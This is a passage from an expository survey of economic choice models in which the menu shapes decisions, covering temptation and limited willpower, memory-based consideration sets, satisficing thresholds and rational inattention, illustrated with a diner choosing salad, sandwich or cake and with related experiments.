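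Masatlioglu and colleagues assume that the analyst knows how the person ranks the dishes in advance and what she picks from each menu, rather than how she ranks the menus. This suits people who misjudge their own self-control, since they don't have to predict what they will do. Three axioms on these data characterise the general version.

- She ranks the options in advance completely, transitively and without ties.
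- Removing a dish that she thinks better than her actual choice doesn't change the choice. If she failed to take the salad, it must have been out of reach, so its absence makes no difference.
- What she takes from a merged menu lies between what she takes from the two parts, in her advance ranking. Masatlioglu and colleagues call this *Choice Betweenness*.

Keeping w the same for all options requires one more axiom, Consistency. Suppose that when z is available, the agent cannot choose y but can choose t. Then t must be more tempting than y. So if she cannot choose x when y is available, she cannot choose x when t is available either.

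At w = 2, she chooses salad when the sandwich is the only alternative, yet her choices show that the sandwich is more tempting. When cake is available, salad is out of reach but the sandwich is not. The same limit applies to both, so the sandwich must be closer to cake in temptation. Cake must also be more tempting than the sandwich, because cake can put salad out of reach and the sandwich can't. Her choices at w = 2 therefore identify the whole temptation ranking, whereas at w = 3 they would identify none of it.

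### Which choices can tell the models apart

In the squared-cost column, she takes salad from both pairs that include it, but not from the full menu. Limited willpower can't produce this pattern. If willpower were the only limit, taking salad over the sandwich and over cake would show that she has enough willpower to choose salad when either is present, and therefore when both are. The pattern also violates Choice Betweenness, which requires that an option chosen from each of two menus also be chosen from their union. Masatlioglu and colleagues write that a convex cost can violate this axiom only with at least four options, but this example does so with three.

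Their four-option example shows a different failure. The options have u = 5.5, 2.5, 1 and 0, and v = 0, 1, 2 and 2.5. Under a squared cost, the person chooses the first option over the third and the second over the fourth, but chooses the third when all four are available. Merging the two menus therefore leads her to choose an option with a lower u than the one she would choose from either menu alone. They prove that every convex cost that isn't linear can lead to such cases if the options are varied enough.

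A cycle, however, is weak evidence for a willpower limit. The squared cost avoids a cycle here only because of the particular numbers used. Multiplying the cost by 1.5 makes salad worth less than cake when the choice is between those two, which produces the column for w = 2. Multiplying it by 2 produces the column for w = 1, and halving it produces the column for w = 3. Masatlioglu and colleagues show that, for any finite list of options, a convex cost can reproduce the choices of a person with constant willpower. With suitable weights, the craving model can also produce every column in the table.

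If we know that the sandwich is more tempting than salad, adding cake still can't make someone switch from the sandwich to salad in any of the three models (convex cost, craving or a constant stock of willpower). This test is much weaker if the analyst can choose v after seeing the choices, which is why preferences over menus, or some other measure of temptation, are useful.

The willpower model also explains why a firm might list a product that nobody buys. Masatlioglu and colleagues study a seller whose customers sign a contract in advance, wrongly believing that they have no self-control problem. Suppose that a price reduces the commitment utility and the temptation utility of a dish by the same amount, and that w = 2. The customer signs up for a meal plan because it offers salad at 10, exactly what salad is worth to her. If the plan also has a sandwich, the seller can charge just under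 9 for it and still tempt her enough that she lacks the willpower to choose the salad. If the seller adds cake at 10.90, it can raise the price of the sandwich to 10.80. The cake is now what makes the salad too hard to choose, and she buys the sandwich, which is worth 7 to her, rather than the cake.

### Evidence from choices between gambles

Much of the evidence for convex costs comes from choices between gambles, where the safer option is assumed to be more tempting. In the *common ratio effect*, people choose $3,000 for certain over an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair divides each chance of winning in the first pair by four. Suppose that the riskier gamble in the first pair is better by 3 in commitment utility and less tempting by 2. If the temptation cost is the square of the difference in temptation, choosing the riskier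 gamble has a cost of 4, which exceeds its benefit of 3. In the second pair, the benefit falls to 0.75 and the difference in temptation falls to 0.5, so the cost is only 0.25 and the person chooses the riskier gamble.

Two of the models make different predictions about a related paradox. People prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. In both pairs, choosing the riskier option means giving up an 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $5 million. The differences in u and v are therefore the same in both pairs, so a model with a convex cost that depends only on the difference in v predicts that people will choose the safer option in both or the riskier option in both. In the craving model, the near-certain million makes the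 first menu more tempting overall, which strengthens the preference for the safer option. Noor and Takeoka count this as evidence for menu-dependent self-control.

In *Risk, Delay, and Convex Self-Control Costs*, Fudenberg and Levine explain the Allais paradox with a convex self-control cost, but they need more structure. In their model, the impulsive self wants to spend the winnings at once, and the long-run self may save part of them. They fit a range of findings with short-run risk aversion of about two and a one-day time horizon for the impulsive self.

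These results show only that temptation could produce the patterns. Other theories of choice under risk explain the same paradoxes without a self-control problem, and it isn't obvious that preferring a certain million is a temptation at all. Noor and Takeoka acknowledge in *Uphill self-control* that further experiments would be needed to establish convexity as the explanation.

### Experiments on temptation itself

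In *Eliciting Temptation and Self-Control Through Menu Choices*, Toussaert (2018) tested whether people want commitment even when they expect to resist temptation. Participants in the laboratory experiment were tempted to read a story during a tedious task. They first ranked menus with and without access to the story. A random mechanism then determined which menu they got, so some of those who wanted commitment still faced the temptation, and Toussaert could observe whether they resisted it.

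Between a quarter and a third of the participants had the menu preferences of Gul and Pesendorfer's self-control types. When they could read the story, virtually all of them resisted, as they had predicted. This is hard to explain if temptation harms people only when they give in, because someone who is sure to resist would have no reason to want the story removed. It is also hard to explain with the willpower model, at least if people value a menu only by what they will choose from it, because resisting within one's limit does not reduce utility in that model. A linear cost, a convex cost and a craving all fit the result. Telling them apart would have required several temptations of different strengths.

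An experiment by Baba Shiv and Alexander Fedorikhin (1999) varied people's capacity to resist temptation. Participants memorised either a two-digit or a seven-digit number, then chose between chocolate cake and fruit salad on their way to another room. When the real desserts were in front of them, 63% of those with the long number chose cake, against 41% of those with the short one. When they saw photographs instead, the figures were 45% and 42%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

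Fudenberg and Levine cite evidence that mental load makes temptation harder to resist as a reason to relax Gul and Pesendorfer's axioms. If remembering a number draws on the same resource as self-control, we can add that load to the temptation a person has to resist. Suppose the long number adds one unit to the temptation at the lunch counter. Under the squared cost, the value of salad next to cake falls from 1 to 10 − 16 = −6 and the value of cake falls from 0 to −1, so she switches to cake. Under a linear cost, both values fall by one unit and her choice stays the same. In the willpower model, remembering the number uses up part of w, and a fall in w from 3 to 2 also makes her switch to cake.

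The argument for convexity assumes that the load adds to the temptation. If the load instead multiplies the cost of self-control, a linear model can also explain the switch to cake. Everyone faced the same two desserts, so the experiment doesn't show whether a more tempting third dessert would have changed how anyone ranked the other two.

The evidence is weaker still for a stock of willpower that people use up. Masatlioglu and colleagues motivate their model with psychological experiments in which self-control seemed to be a limited resource, and *Timing and Self-Control* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2012) adds a variable for how recent self-control affects the present cost of self-control. But in a preregistered replication coordinated by Hagger and colleagues (2016), with more than 2,000 participants in 23 laboratories, a demanding first task had an average effect close to zero on performance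 in a second. The formula with w requires only a fixed limit within a single choice. The replication doesn't refute such a limit, but it makes the usual reason for believing in one less convincing.

Of the experiments mentioned so far, John List's dictator game comes closest to the diner's situation, but we can't tell from his averages how any individual's ranking changed. A more informative design would offer the same people every pair of options as well as the full menu. If someone consistently chose the salad from both pairs that included it but the sandwich from the full menu, those choices would contradict the willpower model, whether or not w varied from option to option.

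An experimenter could distinguish a convex cost from a craving by adding a coin toss between salad and cake to the menu. If the commitment utility of salad is lowered to 9, a person with the squared cost is indifferent between salad and cake, each of which is worth 0 to her. The toss has a commitment utility of 4.5 and lies 1.5 below the cake in temptation, so it is worth 4.5 − 2.25 = 2.25, and she strictly prefers it. In the craving model, the cake fixes the weight, so the cost is proportional to how far the chosen option lies below the cake in temptation, and the toss has half the cost of salad. A person who is indifferent between salad and cake, as she is here if the weight is 3, is therefore indifferent among all three options.

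## Memorability: options that crowd others out of mind

Cake can also change the diner's order without tempting her. Suppose she knows what the counter serves that day and decides on her way there what to order. Cake comes to mind first, then the sandwich, then salad, and she stops once she has thought of two dishes. If the counter has only salad and a sandwich, she thinks of both and picks salad, which she likes best. If it also has cake, she thinks of cake and the sandwich but not salad, and picks the sandwich. She still picks salad when cake is the only alternative. A squared temptation cost can produce the same choices, but this diner's preference is fixed, and a friend could change her order by mentioning the salad.

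In economics, a person's *consideration set* is the set of options she actually weighs. Most economists' models treat forgotten and overlooked options alike, so "recall" here covers both remembering an option and noticing it.

### Fixed chances of recall

Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, let chance determine what comes to mind. Each option x does so with probability γ(x), independently of the others, and the person picks her favourite among those that did. She therefore chooses x when she thinks of x and of nothing better:

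ρ(x, S) = γ(x) × ∏ (1 − γ(y)),

where the product runs over the options y in S that she prefers to x. If nothing comes to mind, she chooses nothing.

A diner prefers a trattoria (x) to a noodle bar (y) and the noodle bar to a pizzeria (z). At first only the trattoria and the noodle bar exist, and she recalls them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8. She goes to the trattoria with probability 0.9, to the noodle bar with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and stays at home with probability 0.02. Then the pizzeria opens, and she recalls it with probability 0.95. She goes there only if she forgets the other two. If her recall of those two is unchanged, she goes to the pizzeria with probability 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.019. Her probabilities of going to the trattoria and the noodle bar stay the same, because the probability of choosing an option depends only on her recall of that option and of those she prefers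 to it.

Adding a better option multiplies an existing option's share by one minus the new option's chance of being recalled, which lowers that share. Adding a worse option has no effect. Regularity therefore holds, since no added option can raise an existing option's share.

How often she chooses an option doesn't reliably show how much she likes it. If she recalled the trattoria only 30% of the time, she would go to the noodle bar with probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, although she likes it less. We can infer her preference from how her choices change when a restaurant closes. She goes to the noodle bar more often if the trattoria closes, but she goes to the trattoria just as often if the noodle bar closes, so she must prefer the trattoria.

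Her chances of recall are also easy to find. The simplest way is to see how often she goes to a restaurant when no other is open. Manzini and Mariotti (2012), in an earlier version of the paper, also derive them from three pairs of options, using only ρ(∅, S), the probability that she chooses nothing:

γ(x) = 1 − √[ρ(∅, {x, y}) × ρ(∅, {x, z}) / ρ(∅, {y, z})].

Here the three probabilities are 0.02, 0.005 and 0.01, so the square root is 0.1 and γ(x) is 0.9. The formula doesn't require knowing which restaurant she prefers.

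### A newcomer that changes recall

Now suppose the pizzeria resembles the trattoria, and when both are open she recalls the trattoria with probability 0.4 instead of 0.9. She still recalls the noodle bar with probability 0.8 and the pizzeria with probability 0.95. Her choices are then as follows.

| Open restaurants | Trattoria | Noodle bar | Pizzeria | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trattoria, noodle bar | 0.9 | 0.08 | – | 0.02 |
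| Trattoria, pizzeria | 0.4 | – | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| Noodle bar, pizzeria | – | 0.8 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| All three | 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.114 | 0.006 |

When the pizzeria opens, the noodle bar's share rises from 0.08 to 0.48. This violates regularity, so no mixture of fixed preferences can produce these shares, even though her own preference never changed. The noodle bar gains because she now often forgets the only restaurant she prefers to it.

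The figures also rule out a fixed chance of recall for each restaurant. In Manzini and Mariotti's model, closing the trattoria must multiply the noodle bar's share by the same factor whatever else is open. Here, closing the trattoria multiplies the share by 10 when there is no pizzeria and by only about 1.7 when there is one.

Ranking the open restaurants by how likely she is to recall them gives an ordering for each choice set. When only the trattoria and the noodle bar are open, the trattoria ranks higher. When all three are open, the pizzeria comes first, the noodle bar second and the trattoria last. An analyst could use these rankings as the primitive ordering >_S. A customer who always goes to the trattoria when it is open would then not be comparable with one who always goes to the noodle bar. The first makes the more memorable choice when two restaurants are open, and the second does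 when all three are.

*The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload* (2025) finds regularity failures of this kind in a different setting, where a person discards some options and then chooses among the rest by a logit rule, with probabilities proportional to the options' values. It proves that her choices satisfy regularity under every logit rule only if she is a utility maximiser. Otherwise, adding an option can make her discard one she used to choose most of the time, and she then chooses the remaining options more often.

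### Interference between memories

Why would a pizzeria make someone forget a trattoria? Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2020), in *Memory, Attention, and Choice*, build on a standard account of memory in psychology. A cue brings similar past experiences to mind, and these make it harder to recall less similar ones, which psychologists call *interference*. If people are thinking of white things in a kitchen, the cue "milk" makes them more likely to think of yogurt and less likely to think of flour. Writing s(e, κ) for the similarity between an experience e and a cue κ, the weight of that experience in memory is

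w(e, κ) = s(e, κ) / (average of s over all remembered experiences).

Suppose a traveller remembers buying water nine times downtown for $1 and once at an airport for $4. When he is at the airport, the airport purchase has a similarity of 1 to the cue and each downtown purchase has a similarity of 0.1. The downtown purchases make up 0.9 of a total similarity of 1.9, or 47%, and the similarity-weighted average price he recalls is about $2.58. After nine more airport purchases at $4, the downtown share falls to 8% and the recalled price rises to $3.75. The downtown memories are as similar to the cue as before, but more airport memories now compete with them for recall.

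In this model, the competing memories are experiences of a single good. They form a norm for its price and quality, and the buyer's valuation responds to surprises relative to that norm. Bordalo and colleagues explicitly leave out the possibility that a bottle of water brings soft drinks to mind, so the restaurant example needs the further assumption that their principle extends from past experiences of one option to rival options. An earlier version comes closer to menu dependence because the choice set itself is the cue, and Bordalo and colleagues write that recent or similar experiences "crowd out others". But a menu that changes the norm can change how much a person values an option as well as whether she thinks of it.

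Interference itself has good experimental support. In cued recall tests, people study pairs of words and then try to recall the partners of a given word. Bordalo and colleagues cite evidence that people are less likely to recall any particular partner when the word appeared in many pairs. In *Memory and Representativeness*, Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues showed participants two groups of images with different mixes of colours. Making a colour rarer in one group significantly increased how often people recalled it in the other, as expected if memories of the two groups compete.

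But similarity can also help recall. A new pizzeria might remind someone that she likes Italian food, and so bring the trattoria to mind. The example is therefore consistent with the psychology, which doesn't predict whether a particular new option will help or hinder recall of the others. There is also some evidence that each option has a fixed chance of being recalled. Manzini and Mariotti cite household purchase data from van Nierop and colleagues (2010), in which unobserved influences on whether people considered one brand appeared unrelated to those for other brands.

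### Memory on the chessboard

The largest study of memory in actual choices, *The Memory Premium* (Salant, Spenkuch and Almog, 2025), analyses the opening moves of nearly 150,000 experienced chess players in their first online game of Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back rank. Openings memorised for ordinary chess may be bad in the new position. Salant and colleagues count a move as in memory if the player has opened at least one ordinary game with it, and they measure the quality of each move with a chess engine.

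Players were 3.8 to 4.5 percentage points more likely to choose a move in memory than an equally good one that wasn't. This is a large effect, equal to 75–89% of the average frequency with which players chose a move. Going from the 5th to the 95th percentile in quality changed that frequency by only about 3.2 points. The memory effect was larger when the starting position looked more like an ordinary board and when the player had used the move more recently or more often. It was subject to interference, and it shrank with practice but levelled off at about 2.5 points after roughly 25 games.

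Most of this evidence compares moves that may differ in other ways, such as how natural they look. Salant and colleagues therefore also examined what happened after a player used a move for the first time in ordinary chess. Its frequency in that player's Chess960 games rose by 0.2 to 0.4 points. That is much less than the overall premium, but playing a move once makes it only slightly easier to remember, and players had used the moves behind the main estimate more than a hundred times on average.

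The players could see the whole board, so they hadn't forgotten that other moves existed. A premium could arise because they overestimated familiar moves, because they disliked the uncertainty of unfamiliar ones, or because they examined familiar moves first and stopped at one that seemed good enough. In a revised version of the paper, Salant and colleagues report a laboratory experiment that favours another explanation, in which people use memory to choose which options to consider carefully. This supports models with a consideration set. It doesn't show that adding a memorable option reverses the recall order of two others, since nobody tested how adding a move to a position affects the rest.

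### What may happen as the set grows

Manzini and Mariotti prove that if γ can vary freely with the choice set, the model can reproduce any choice frequencies in which every option, and choosing nothing, has a positive probability, whatever strict preference it assumes. For example, someone with the opposite preference, who likes the pizzeria best and the trattoria least, would match the bottom row of the table if she recalled the pizzeria with probability 0.114, the noodle bar with 0.542 and the trattoria with 0.985. Models with varying recall therefore need to restrict how it varies in order to make testable predictions.

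Brady and Rehbeck (2016), in *Menu-Dependent Stochastic Feasibility*, put the restriction on whole sets of options. Each set T has a weight w(T), and the probability that exactly the options in T come to mind is

μ(T, S) = w(T) / (sum of the weights of all subsets of S, including the empty one).

Two options can thus tend to come to mind together or keep each other out, which independent recall doesn't allow. When an option leaves S, the sets that contain it disappear and the probabilities of the remaining sets all rise by the same factor. Brady and Rehbeck describe T as the set of options that turn out to be available, as when a shop has run out of some goods, but the formula also works for recall, where others call it *logit attention*. The model includes Manzini and Mariotti's as a special case and can violate regularity. In a supplement, Brady and Rehbeck discuss a person who instead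 draws a set from the complete list of options and then drops those missing from S. Her choices fit a random utility model, because each draw acts like a fixed ranking.

In *A Random Attention Model*, Cattaneo, Ma and colleagues (2017) assume only that removing an option outside T from the choice set S does not lower the probability that exactly the options in T come to mind. Logit attention satisfies this condition, called *monotonic attention*, as do many other rules, such as a shopper looking only at the first page of search results.

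*Attention Overload* (Cattaneo, Cheung and colleagues, 2021) instead makes an assumption about each option separately, that the probability of considering it never rises when the choice set grows. The diner who can keep only two dishes in mind fits this assumption. If people go through the options in a fixed personal order and stop after a fixed number, anyone who reaches an option in a large set also reaches it in every subset that contains it.

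A person may still look at more options in total as the set grows. Someone who examines three options out of four and six out of twelve looks at twice as many in the larger set, but each option's chance of getting her attention falls from 75% to 50% if she picks them at random. Cattaneo and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study by Thomas, Molter and Krajbich (2021) that found this pattern. Overload also doesn't mean that people choose nothing more often. If someone facing two options considers both half the time and neither the other half, each option gets her attention half the time, and she chooses nothing half the time. If she instead always considers exactly one, each equally often, each option still gets her attention half the time, but she always chooses something.

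The two inequalities can support different conclusions from the same choices. In the *attraction effect*, which Huber, Payne and Puto reported in 1982, adding an inferior option c to a pair a and b makes people more likely to choose a, the option that is clearly better than c. Under monotonic attention, this rise reveals that a is better than c, which is true by design. Under attention overload, it reveals that b is better than a. That inference is strange when the experimenters chose a and b to be hard to compare. It is also invalid if c raises a's share by drawing attention to a, which attention overload rules out.

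Other choice data are consistent with overload but not with monotonic attention. Suppose someone chooses a over b and a over c 80% of the time each, splits evenly between b and c, and chooses a, b and c with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 when all three are available. Monotonic attention would imply both that b is better than c and that c is better than b, which is impossible. Under overload, a is better than both b and c.

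### Separating recall from preference

Both inequalities hold in the restaurant example, and together they reveal the diner's whole preference. She chose the noodle bar 8% of the time when the trattoria was the only alternative and 48% of the time when the pizzeria was open too.

- If she had chosen the noodle bar only when the pizzeria was out of mind, monotonic attention would have made that choice at least as likely before the pizzeria opened. It was less likely, so she must sometimes have thought of both and picked the noodle bar. She prefers it to the pizzeria.
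- If she preferred the noodle bar to the trattoria, her share of 0.08 in the pair would equal her chance of recalling the noodle bar. But she recalls it at least 48% of the time when all three are open, and overload doesn't allow recall to rise as the set grows. She must therefore prefer the trattoria.

Given this preference, the choices also show that the recall order flips between the pair and the full set. The trattoria is her favourite, so she goes there whenever she thinks of it, and its chance of recall is exactly 0.9 in the pair and 0.4 in the full set. The noodle bar's chance of recall is between 0.48 and 0.8 in both cases, because she chooses it 48% of the time from the full set and only 80% of the time when nothing else is open.

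The pizzeria's place in the recall order remains unknown. Logit attention also reproduces every number in the table with weights of 1 for no restaurant; 9, 4 and 19 for the trattoria, the noodle bar and the pizzeria alone; 36 for the trattoria and the noodle bar; 13/3 for the trattoria and the pizzeria; 76 for the noodle bar and the pizzeria; and 52/3 for all three. Her preference is the same as before, but when all three are open, she now recalls the pizzeria with probability 0.7 instead of 0.95, less often than the noodle bar. Both inequalities still hold, so they don't determine which restaurant is the most memorable.

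A stronger assumption about attention lets an analyst infer more about preferences, but the inferences may be wrong. In an example from *A Random Attention Model*, a customer who prefers c to a and a to b uses two search engines on devices that show different numbers of results. Her choices fit logit attention, and an analyst who assumes that model will conclude that she likes a best and c least. An analyst who assumes only monotonic attention will correctly conclude that she prefers a to b, but won't be able to rank c. Attention overload also holds in this example. Adding b to a choice between a and c raises a's share of her choices from 0.15 to 0.50, so an analyst who also assumes overload can infer that she prefers c to a, which completes her true ranking.

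Models with fixed chances of recall have a different problem, because the same choices fit a person who forgets nothing but whose tastes vary. Manzini and Mariotti describe someone who is "in the mood" for option x with probability γ(x), and otherwise would rather have nothing than x. She chooses each option as often as the forgetful person does, but the two react differently to mistakes. If a waiter brings a better dish than the one ordered, a diner who had forgotten about it will be pleased, while one who wasn't in the mood for it will be annoyed.

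Inferring preferences also depends heavily on observing how often people choose nothing. If a person keeps thinking until at least one option comes to mind, they always choose something, and choice data on only two options are consistent with preferring either one.

Some options may always come to mind, such as a famous brand of shoe or a neighbour's television. Bansal (2025), in *Random Attention and Unobserved Reference Alternatives*, shows that an analyst can identify these options from a person's choices if every combination of the other options has some chance of coming to mind with them. One sign is that the person always chooses such an option when it is the only one on offer. She never chooses an option she likes less when this one is available, so her choices also show which options she ranks above it and which below. But they may not show how she ranks two options that she likes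 better than it, even under monotonic attention. If each option comes to mind independently of the others, her choices reveal the full ranking.

People differ in their preferences as well as in what they recall. *A Random Attention and Utility Model* (2021) requires the distribution of preferences to stay the same across choice sets, because a model in which preferences and recall can both change freely fits any data. In *Category-dependent preferences and stochastic choice*, Ryan (2026) assumes that a category of options comes to mind at random and that a person's preferences depend on that category.

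Knowing the order in which people see the options helps to separate the two. The latest version of *Attention Overload* (September 2026) models people who read down a list and may stop at any point. The chance of reaching an item is the chance of reaching the previous one times a probability of continuing. Cattaneo and colleagues apply this model to an experiment by Wang and Zhu (2025) on transport choice. They use the choices to estimate the share of participants who prefer one option to another, then compare the estimates with rankings that participants reported separately. For all six pairs of options, the confidence interval for the difference included zero.

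Without such information, an analyst can assume less and accept a less precise answer. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues, 2021) studied households choosing a deductible for car insurance, and assumed only that each household considered at least a minimum number of the available deductibles, set at two or more. Expected utility with low risk aversion could explain the data, but more than three in four households must have chosen from a limited set. An agent may have quoted only some of the deductibles, or the household may have ruled out the high ones for lack of savings, so the cause need not be memory.

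## Information-processing costs that depend on the choice set

A diner who remembers every dish and feels no temptation may still choose worse from a long menu than from a short one, because comparing dishes takes effort. She may ignore small differences, learn only what is worth the effort, or accept some mistakes. In each case her tastes stay fixed, but the ranking an observer would infer from her choices can change with the choice set.

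### Rankings that blur as the set grows

In the 1950s Herbert Simon argued that people lack the information and computing power to find the best option, and suggested that they instead *satisfice*, choosing one that is good enough. In *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior*, Tyson (2005) traces this behavior to preferences that a person has but doesn't always perceive. Each choice set S has its own ranking, which contains only the preferences she perceives when she faces S. These rankings are *nested*, meaning that if she perceives in S that x is better than y, she also perceives it in every subset of S that contains both.

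Nestedness rests on the idea that adding options never makes a decision simpler. Tyson discusses a possible counterexample, in which someone who must choose between a firing squad and the electric chair would find the decision much easier if dinner at Buckingham Palace were a third option, but this violates nestedness only if the invitation helps her see which execution is better. Sen's invitation to tea does violate nestedness, because the added option itself gives the chooser information.

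Frick (2016), in *Monotone threshold representations*, describes the blurring with a number. The person finds an option x in S acceptable if

u(x) ≥ max u − θ(S),

where the maximum runs over the options in S. The tolerance θ(S) never falls when the set grows. Suppose salad is worth 10 to the diner, the sandwich 8 and cake 5. When there is only salad and a sandwich, θ is 1, so she accepts only salad. With all three dishes on the menu, θ is 3. She still rejects cake, which is 5 worse than salad, but now she finds both salad and the sandwich acceptable.

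A larger choice set can blur a preference between two options but can't reverse it. Tyson proves that if the rankings are nested and have no ties, they all come from a single fixed ranking. This is because the ranking of the full set, having no ties, distinguishes every pair of options, and nestedness preserves these distinctions in every smaller set. Frick likewise notes that a person who fits the threshold model is fully rational in the usual sense if every set has exactly one acceptable option.

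If the diner *always* takes the sandwich from the full menu, something besides her blurred ranking must be breaking the tie. Perhaps the sandwiches are next to the till and she takes the nearest acceptable dish. Tyson suggests that advertising and shop displays can work this way. But an analyst who allows any tie-breaker can explain any choice by making θ so large that every dish is always acceptable. To test the model, the analyst has to know all the dishes a person is willing to take from a given menu, which requires watching her choose from it many times.

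### What her acceptable options reveal

With such data, two kinds of observation reveal what she prefers. If she accepts x from some set and rejects y from the same set, x must be better than y. If adding x to a set makes her reject something she used to accept, x must be better than everything in the original set. Her tolerance can't shrink when the set grows, so only a new best option could make her reject the old one. Frick proves that a person's choices fit the threshold model exactly when these inferences never form a cycle.

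Suppose someone accepts either dish when choosing between salad and cake, but accepts only salad when a sandwich is added. A model in which tolerance grows with the set cannot produce these choices. In such a model, adding the sandwich could make her reject cake only if the sandwich were better than salad. But she accepts salad and rejects the sandwich when all three are available, so salad must be better than the sandwich. A general satisficing model can produce these choices because it lets the standard of acceptability vary freely from one set to another.

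Tyson's model of satisficing is stricter than Frick's because it requires the person to sort the options in each set into clear grades. Frick gives the example of a shopper who ignores price differences of less than 10 cents between otherwise equally good candy bars. Offered bars at 95 and 99 cents, she might buy either. If the shop adds one for 87 cents, she rejects the 99-cent bar because it costs 12 cents more than the new one, but she might still buy the 95-cent bar. Tyson's model rules this out. Her choices would put the 87-cent and 95-cent bars in the same grade and the 99-cent bar in a lower one, so she must see that the 95-cent bar is better than the 99-cent bar. By nestedness, she would also have seen this before the shop added the 87-cent bar, and would have rejected the 99-cent bar then.

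Frick cites a review by Susan Broniarczyk that found a pattern closer to the candy example, in which accuracy first rises as a shop adds products and later falls. In a 1982 study by Naresh Malhotra, people chose among hypothetical houses after describing their ideal one. They picked the house closest to their ideal 34% of the time when there were 15 houses and 23% when there were 25.

That fall is weak evidence that θ rises. The accuracy of picking at random would also have fallen, from about 7% to 4%. Accuracy can fall even with a constant θ, because a larger set tends to contain more houses nearly as good as the best. Better evidence would be a person who never takes the sandwich when salad is the only alternative but sometimes takes it when cake is also available. A constant threshold, which Duncan Luce studied in 1956, rules this out, because any option acceptable in a set is acceptable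 in every subset that contains it.

Forgetting or overlooking the salad could produce the same choices. *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload* therefore gives conditions that distinguish limited attention from a weak ability to discriminate between options. It counts a failure of regularity as choice overload only if the failure leaves the person worse off.

### Paying for information

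In models of *rational inattention*, a person knows which options she has but not how good they are, and decides how much to find out. In Matějka and McKay's *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015), she can ask any questions she likes, at a cost proportional to how much the answers reduce her uncertainty. Uncertainty is measured by *entropy*, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to resolve it.

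It is wasteful to pay for two different answers that lead to the same choice. Her problem therefore reduces to deciding how likely she is to choose each option in each possible state of the world. Write p(x) for the probability that she chooses x when the true values of the options are given by u, and P_S(x) for the average of p(x) over all the states she thinks possible. Her information cost is then the average over these states of

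λ × Σ p(x) log [p(x) / P_S(x)],

where λ is the price of a unit of information. The cost is zero if she chooses with the same probabilities in every state, since she can do that without learning anything.

Raising p(x) slightly in one state changes her net payoff at the rate u(x) − λ log [p(x) / P_S(x)]. At the optimum, this rate must be the same for every option that she chooses in that state with positive probability, because otherwise she could gain by shifting probability from one to another. Calling the common rate m and solving for p(x) gives P_S(x) × exp[(u(x) − m)/λ]. Since the probabilities add up to one, m drops out and the result is

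p(x) = P_S(x) exp[u(x)/λ] / Σ P_S(y) exp[u(y)/λ],

where the sum runs over the options y in S.

This is the logit rule that economists use to estimate demand, except that the score of each option is u(x) + λ log P_S(x) instead of u(x). The second term acts as a cost of −λ log P_S(x), which is zero for an option she always chooses and large for one she seldom chooses. This cost depends on the whole menu, because the other options affect what is worth learning. The ranking of two options by score can therefore reverse when the menu changes.

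If all the options look alike to her before she asks any questions, they have the same P_S, and the ordinary logit rule holds. The extra term also disappears as information becomes free. She then picks the best option without error, and her prior beliefs only break ties (Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues, 2021, *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*).

Matějka and McKay use the formula to answer an objection to logit that Gérard Debreu raised in 1960. A traveller takes a red bus half the time and a train half the time. The city then adds a blue bus that differs from the red one only in colour. Under the ordinary logit rule, she now takes each of the three a third of the time, although nothing relevant to choosing between bus and train has changed. A rationally inattentive traveller who knows that the buses are equally good treats them as one option, so she still takes the train half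 the time. If she divides her other trips evenly between the buses, P_S for the red bus falls from 1/2 to 1/4 and its score drops by λ log 2, though she likes it as much as before.

### A new dish that makes it worth asking

Rational inattention also implies that a person may never choose some of the options, however they turn out. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2019), in *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets, and Stochastic Choice*, give necessary and sufficient conditions for her behavior to be optimal, and these identify the options that she considers. One can derive the test from Matějka and McKay's maximisation problem. For each option x in S, take the average, over the states she thinks possible, of

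exp[u(x)/λ] / Σ P_S(y) exp[u(y)/λ].

This average must equal one for every option she sometimes chooses, and can't exceed one for any other. If it exceeded one for an option she never chooses, she would gain by choosing it with a small probability.

Suppose a van delivers either fish or vegetables to the lunch counter each morning. The diner knows that it brings fish three days out of four, but finding out what it brought today takes effort. Salad is worth 1 to her on vegetable days and 0 on fish days, and a sandwich is worth ½ on any day. One bit of information costs her 0.5 units of utility, so exp[u/λ] = 4^u.

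If she always buys the sandwich, the denominator in the test is 2 every day. The ratio for salad is then 1/2 on fish days and 4/2 on vegetable days, for an average of 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.875. This is less than one, so her best option is to ask nothing and always buy the sandwich.

The counter then adds a fish stew, worth 1.5 on fish days and −1.5 on vegetable days. The stew's average value is about 3, so it is worth considering, but she can't safely order it without some idea of what the van brought. Once she finds out, she might as well use that to choose salad on the right days. Solving the equations again gives the following probabilities.

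| Menu and day | Salad | Sandwich | Stew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad and sandwich, any day | 0% | 100% | – |
| All three, fish day | 4% | 0% | 96% |
| All three, vegetable day | 92% | 0% | 8% |
| All three, average | 26% | 0% | 74% |

Adding the stew raises the probability of salad from zero to 26%, which violates regularity. Matějka and McKay prove that this can happen with three options of this kind if the stakes of the risky one are high enough. The diner's tastes and beliefs are the same with both menus.

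Caplin and colleagues find that in simple settings people choose among the options that are best on their own merits, while in richer settings identifying the options they consider requires looking at the whole set. In this example, salad is worth considering only because of the stew. If a friend had mentioned salad when the menu was shorter, a diner who had forgotten it would have bought it, but this diner would not. She would have bought it if the friend had told her that the van had brought vegetables. Her score for salad rises relative to her score for the sandwich when the stew appears, and an analyst who took these scores as measures of her taste would wrongly conclude that the stew had made her like salad more.

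### Costs of choosing precisely

Choosing may be costly even for someone who knows the value of every option, because it takes care to avoid slips. In a 2015 model by Drew Fudenberg, Ryota Iijima and Tomasz Strzalecki, a person chooses her own choice probabilities to maximise

Σ [u(x) p(x) − c(p(x))],

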